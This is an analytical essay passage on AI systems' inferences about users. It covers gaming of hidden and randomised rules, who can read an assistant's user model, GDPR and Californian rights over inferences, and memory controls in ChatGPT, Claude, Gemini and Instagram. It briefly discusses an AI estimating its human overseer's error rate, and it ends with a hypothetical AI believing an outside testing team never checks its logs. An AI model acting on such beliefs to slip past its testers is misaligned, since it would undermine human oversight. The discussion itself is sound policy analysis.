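A developer might respond by hiding any entry that people have a reason to falsify. Hardt and colleagues warn that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions they produce. They accept that secrecy may still be necessary in some cases.

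People also act on guesses when nobody tells them the rule. In the music experiment, participants who were told that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing. The uninformed group probably used likes because they assumed the player was counting them.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines what happens when people respond to an estimate of a hidden rule. The Jury can no longer predict what they will do, because it doesn't know what they think the rule is. Suppose the school secretly requires 139 books, expecting parents to find out, but parents hear a rumour that the figure is 120. Families who started with 100 books buy 20 and the school rejects them, so their gaming fails. But the school also rejects children it wanted, whose families started with 125 books and saw no need to buy more.

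Age prediction shows a similar effect, in that making a model hard to influence blocks corrections as well as deception. Common Sense Media's testers knew what kinds of signal OpenAI uses, spent a week trying to make their accounts look like teenagers', and failed. Someone trying to look older might find the prediction just as hard to influence. But a real 13-year-old who had signed up as an adult and later wanted the safeguards couldn't have got them by telling ChatGPT the truth, at least during that week.

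*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that concealing a fixed rule stops being an advantage once people pool what they have learned about it. It also proves that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed rule.

Randomness can deter gaming even when everyone knows how the system works. Suppose a person again gains 2 from being accepted, and loses 1.2 by faking the evidence for one test. If that is the only test, faking leaves them better off. But if the system tosses a coin to choose between two tests after people have prepared, and the fake evidence helps with only one of them, faking gains them 1 on average, which is less than the 1.2 they lose.

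The overseer's 40 cases could work the same way. A colleague could tell her every kind of error they might contain, then draw the cases at random from a large pool when she was ready to start. Even if she could see the AI's estimate of her error rate and knew exactly how the AI arrived at it, preparing for the test would still mean getting better at finding errors.

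## Who else should see the model, and what do laws and products allow?

The colleague who marks those 40 cases will learn how often the evaluator makes mistakes. So will anyone else who can open the AI's estimate of her, who might include her manager, the company that built the AI and a regulator. Each of them could find problems that she can't, but could also use the information against her.

### Four possible readers

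| Reader | What they are well placed to detect | How they could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The person modelled | Wrong facts about herself, and inferences she didn't want anyone to make | Falsifying entries that decide what she can have |
| The business deploying the AI | An assistant that misjudges its customers or staff as a group | Deciding whom to promote, dismiss or charge more |
| The developer | Latent beliefs, patterns across many users, and their causes in the training data | Targeting advertising, or training the AI until the reading looks harmless |
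| An independent auditor | A display that doesn't match what the AI uses, or a developer that overstates its own checks | Leaking personal data or trade secrets, or going easy on a developer that pays for the audit |

The developer can detect the most problems. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, which no user could have done. But the developer also has the most to gain from a favorable reading, so an auditor with the same access is a useful check. The deploying business is the most awkward case, because it often has power over the people the model describes and usually needs to know little about each of them.

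### When the employer can read it

Suppose a company gives its 1,000 employees an AI assistant. Over a few months, an accountant asks it how to word a request for shorter days, how to claim for physiotherapy, and how the basics of a new lease rule work. The assistant infers that she has a chronic back condition and is weak on lease accounting. Both inferences help her, because the assistant starts splitting long tasks into shorter ones and explaining the lease rule from the beginning.

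Her employer has some legitimate interest in the second inference. If 30 accountants are struggling with the rule, the company should probably pay for a course. But her manager could also use the entry to decide on promotions. A colleague who understands the rule no better, but guesses instead of asking, would have a clean record. Once employees realise this, many will stop asking the assistant about anything they don't know, and the employer will no longer be able to see what they struggle with.

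The employer has a much weaker claim to the health inference, which is also likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have a chronic back condition, and the assistant infers one for 80% of them and for 5% of everyone else. It would name 40 people who have the condition and about 48 who don't. A manager who avoided giving demanding work to anyone named would be wrong about more than half of them and would be discriminating against the rest.

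Totals for large groups would give the employer most of the benefit with much less risk. In a team of three, a total of one would be easy to trace to a person, so the company would need a minimum group size. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar rule for location data. Before storing a location with someone's Gemini activity, Google replaces it with a general area of more than 3 square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users.

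Current workplace products protect employees' privacy unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owner of a company account can turn memory on for the organisation but can't view or edit an employee's individual memories. But administrators can export the organisation's data, including memory entries. The exports also include "incognito" chats, which Claude keeps out of the employee's history and which she might expect to be private.

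Claude saves health information only if both the organisation and the employee have turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Competence isn't on Anthropic's list of sensitive topics, and Claude remembers people's roles, working styles and projects by default. A note about the accountant's competence with leases is therefore more likely to appear in an export than a note about the accountant's back.

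Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, can also learn from an employee's email, calendar and documents once she connects them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, as of March 2026, memory is on by default and an administrator can turn it off for everyone. The employee can't turn off the core feature herself, but she can disconnect sources and delete memories she asked the assistant to save. Google Cloud explains how to view those saved memories but not how to view what the assistant has worked out from her email.

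### Rights over inferences in Europe

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers this kind of inference. It defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The accountant can ask for the personal data her employer holds about her, have mistakes corrected, and in some circumstances have data erased. With some exceptions, she also has a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects her.

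The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how these rights work in practice. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her information implying that her credit was very good. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, since the profile actually used had led to the refusal. CK seems to have received a different record from the one used to assess her.

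The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system is, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms she can understand. A formula or a list of every step in the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to the auditor's novice-to-expert test.

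CK also has a right to see the profile itself, including data Dun & Bradstreet generated about her. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she can see. The ruling doesn't allow laws like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

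An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to get more information, including a list of other scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice didn't give her a right to that list and left the authority or court to decide how much of such material she may see. CK can read her profile and have it corrected, but she may depend on an official to verify that it is the one the company used.

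The right to an explanation applies mainly to automated decisions with serious consequences, so it wouldn't help the student whose assistant gave a thin answer about scheduling. The accountant's case depends on how her manager uses the assistant. In an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score to start, carry out or end a contract. The same rule might apply if her manager dismissed people largely because of the assistant's competence ratings. It probably wouldn't if the manager only glanced at them, but the accountant could still ask to see her rating.

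### A right to reasonable inferences

Correcting an inference is harder than correcting a fact. The accountant can show that she has no back condition, but "weak on lease accounting" is a judgement, and "likely to leave within a year" is a prediction that nobody can check yet. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) argued that European law gives people much weaker control over such conclusions than over the data they supply. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the paper, *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*, describes these conclusions as assumptions that people "cannot predict, understand, or refute".

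Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them. A company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

This right would let the accountant's employer use an inference for some purposes but not others. Her questions about leases are a reasonable basis for offering her a course, but a poor one for refusing her a promotion, because they partly reflect how willing she is to ask. Her question about physiotherapy shouldn't affect her promotion at all, even if the assistant is right about her back. A right to see the model would only let her learn that the inference existed, whereas this right could stop her employer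 from using it.

The law has moved some way towards Wachter's position since then. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) disputed the common claim that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation. Eight years later, the court found that it does. But while CK has a right to find out how the company reached its conclusion, the company doesn't have to show in advance that drawing the conclusion was reasonable.

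### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", such as inferences about their preferences, behaviour, intelligence and abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those it generated internally. The business can keep secret the algorithm it used to make the inferences. Since 2023 the act has also fully covered employees and given people a right to correct inaccurate information.

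The right to delete is narrower. It covers information the business collected from the person, so it may not cover inferences the business made itself. A Californian accountant could therefore see the note about her back and dispute it, but might not be able to have it deleted.

### Do these laws reach activations?

The Court of Justice's ruling concerned a credit profile that a company had produced and passed on, and it doesn't mention activations. The GDPR arguably covers them anyway. Its definition of profiling isn't limited to written records, and data that a company generates about someone can count as personal data. If the network represents the accountant as having a bad back while it answers her, and the company knows who she is, the activations contain information about an identifiable person.

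In practice, a right of access would be of little use to her. A company normally has no reason to keep activations after the assistant has replied, and she couldn't understand a copy until someone decoded it. It is also unclear what correcting an activation would involve, since the network will compute new ones from her next message.

In 2024, California amended its Consumer Privacy Act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This wording most naturally describes facts about people that a network has memorised in training. An AI's belief about a person that forms during one conversation and then disappears is harder to call a profile.

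The European right to an explanation probably covers more, because it concerns how a decision came about. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications, and the model infers from an applicant's spelling that she is poor and rejects her. An explanation that mentioned only the figures on her form would leave out part of what the system "actually applied". The lender could check for this without a decoder by correcting the spelling and running the application again to see whether the decision changed.

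If someone decodes the activations and saves "probable back condition" next to the accountant's name, that becomes an ordinary record she can ask to see. This gives companies a reason not to decode activations, since they would have more to disclose. Written reasoning falls between undecoded activations and a saved record. Google lists "model thinking steps" and "personalised insights" among the data it collects from Gemini users, so it already treats both as information about them.

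### What users can see and change

These controls change often. Three of the four products below gained new ones between June and November 2026.

| Product | What users can see | How they can change it | What deleting involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | A summary, and sometimes a list of sources under an answer | Type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it | Possibly the memory, the original chat, and any file or connected app with the same fact |
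| Claude (from 25 August 2026) | A list of topics, each a short file | Edit a topic, or ask for a change in a chat | Deleting the topic, since deleting the original chat doesn't remove it |
| Gemini (from 10 November 2026) | A summary sorted into categories, with a history of changes | Edit the text, or type a request | Removing the detail, and possibly the original chats and any connected app that contains it |
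| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" (throughout the app from 10 June 2026) | A summary of topics, and labels on some posts | Ask for more or less of a topic, or add one | Removing the topic |

In ChatGPT, "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but not past chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. OpenAI also makes limited use of personal context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", even when memory is off. Parents can manage memory for a linked teenager's account, so they have some control over a model of someone else.

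SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates Claude's current system to 25 August. Under the older system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory, so a user who learned the old rule may now wrongly assume that a detail is gone. Claude never saves some information, such as criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Anthropic tells users they can see "exactly what Claude remembers". Jarin and colleagues' audit found a few details that the memory page didn't show, but it predates the August change and would need to be repeated.

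Gemini had no comparable page when Jarin and colleagues tested it. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the new summary is officially for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan. It also worked on a free account abroad, in a web browser but not in the mobile app. Memory itself had already reached more people, and many had it for months before they had a summary of it. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reports that the British launch began on 29 April 2026, with the setting on by default.

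*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a test of the editing controls a day after the launch. Gemini's summary of Ellis listed her two cats. After she asked Gemini to remove this fact, it could no longer say how many cats she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats. This is harmless when the fact is about cats, but if the accountant deleted "chronic back condition" and the assistant remembered that she had removed something about her back, it would still know most of the secret.

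Users also can't delete some copies of their chats. People who work for Google or its contractors review a sample of chats, and Google keeps these for up to three years even if the user deletes them, though it disconnects them from the user's account.

Instagram offers a comparison because it recommends posts instead of answering questions. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm on 10 December 2025, at first only for Reels, its short videos, and only in the United States. The feature expanded to the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, and is now available worldwide in English. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows users which interest led to the recommendation but not why Instagram inferred that they like running, which Kay's imaginary reader Jane would have wanted to trace.

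Instagram's Your Algorithm lists topics rather than traits such as age, income or health. A user can also share her list with her followers. Instagram promises that recommendations will adapt when she edits the list. Measuring how much they adapt would require a test like Mamie and van den Bergh's, which found that editing a recommender's text profile hardly changed its ranking.

None of the four products shows what the network infers from a message as it answers.

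### Should disclosure be a duty?

Viégas argues for disclosure by comparing AI to early steam locomotives, which had controls for starting and stopping but no gauges for things like water consumption. Some exploded, and engineers later built special carriages to measure what the engines were doing. In Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that displaying the model's assumptions would help people realise that its answers aren't objective. For example, one chatbot's stated preference was for smaller government when the user claimed to be a conservative man, and for larger government when the user claimed to be a liberal woman. The article lists political incentives and technical barriers among the obstacles to such displays.

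Companies have started to show users more even though no law requires these particular designs, which weakens the case for a duty to disclose. But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out. CK's case is a warning, because the information she received contradicted the profile that led to her refusal. A common standard would also help auditors compare products, which is difficult when each company redesigns its memory page every few months.

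The privacy objection is that a readable model is easier to steal or misuse than the conversations behind it. Someone who borrows an unlocked phone could find a health problem in a summary in a minute, while finding it in a year of chats would take hours. Governments can also demand stored data, and Google mentions such requests among its reasons for processing Gemini users' information. A law that required companies to decode every latent inference would make them write down millions of sensitive guesses that nobody had recorded.

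A model of one person also contains information about others. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user asking for an update for her manager. Claude "already knows who that is" and how the manager likes updates written. The manager may never have used Claude, but if she has a right to see what it has stored about her, she might learn what her employee told it in confidence. The Court of Justice's approach, where an authority weighs the interests in each case, could settle occasional disputes like this but not thousands a day.

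The security objection is that people will game what they can see. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some details of fraud detection, for instance, but a weak one for withholding a note about someone's diet or job.

Trade secrets are the weakest of the three objections, at least in Europe. A company can tell a person what it has concluded about her without revealing its method, and it can give sensitive material to an official instead. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the personal data and other information they need, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. They may not, however, have enough people who can interpret a probe or a decoder.

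The case for a duty is therefore strongest for stored records, which companies can show accurately and cheaply. For latent models, a duty to display every reading to users would be premature, because one of the better decoders misreported the model's assumption about gender in about a quarter of conversations. A duty to test would be more practical. The developer would change one trait of the user at a time, measure how the answers change, and give an auditor the results and the means to repeat the test. Most of the personal data for the test could be invented.

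These laws would help some overseers more than others. An evaluator has the same rights as anyone else if the AI's records identify her, though she might prefer erasure to access, because she wants the AI to know as little about her as possible. But the GDPR protects only living people, so an organisation has no right under it to see what an AI believes about it. If an AI believed that "the outside testing team never checks the log files", the team would have to negotiate with the developer to see that belief.
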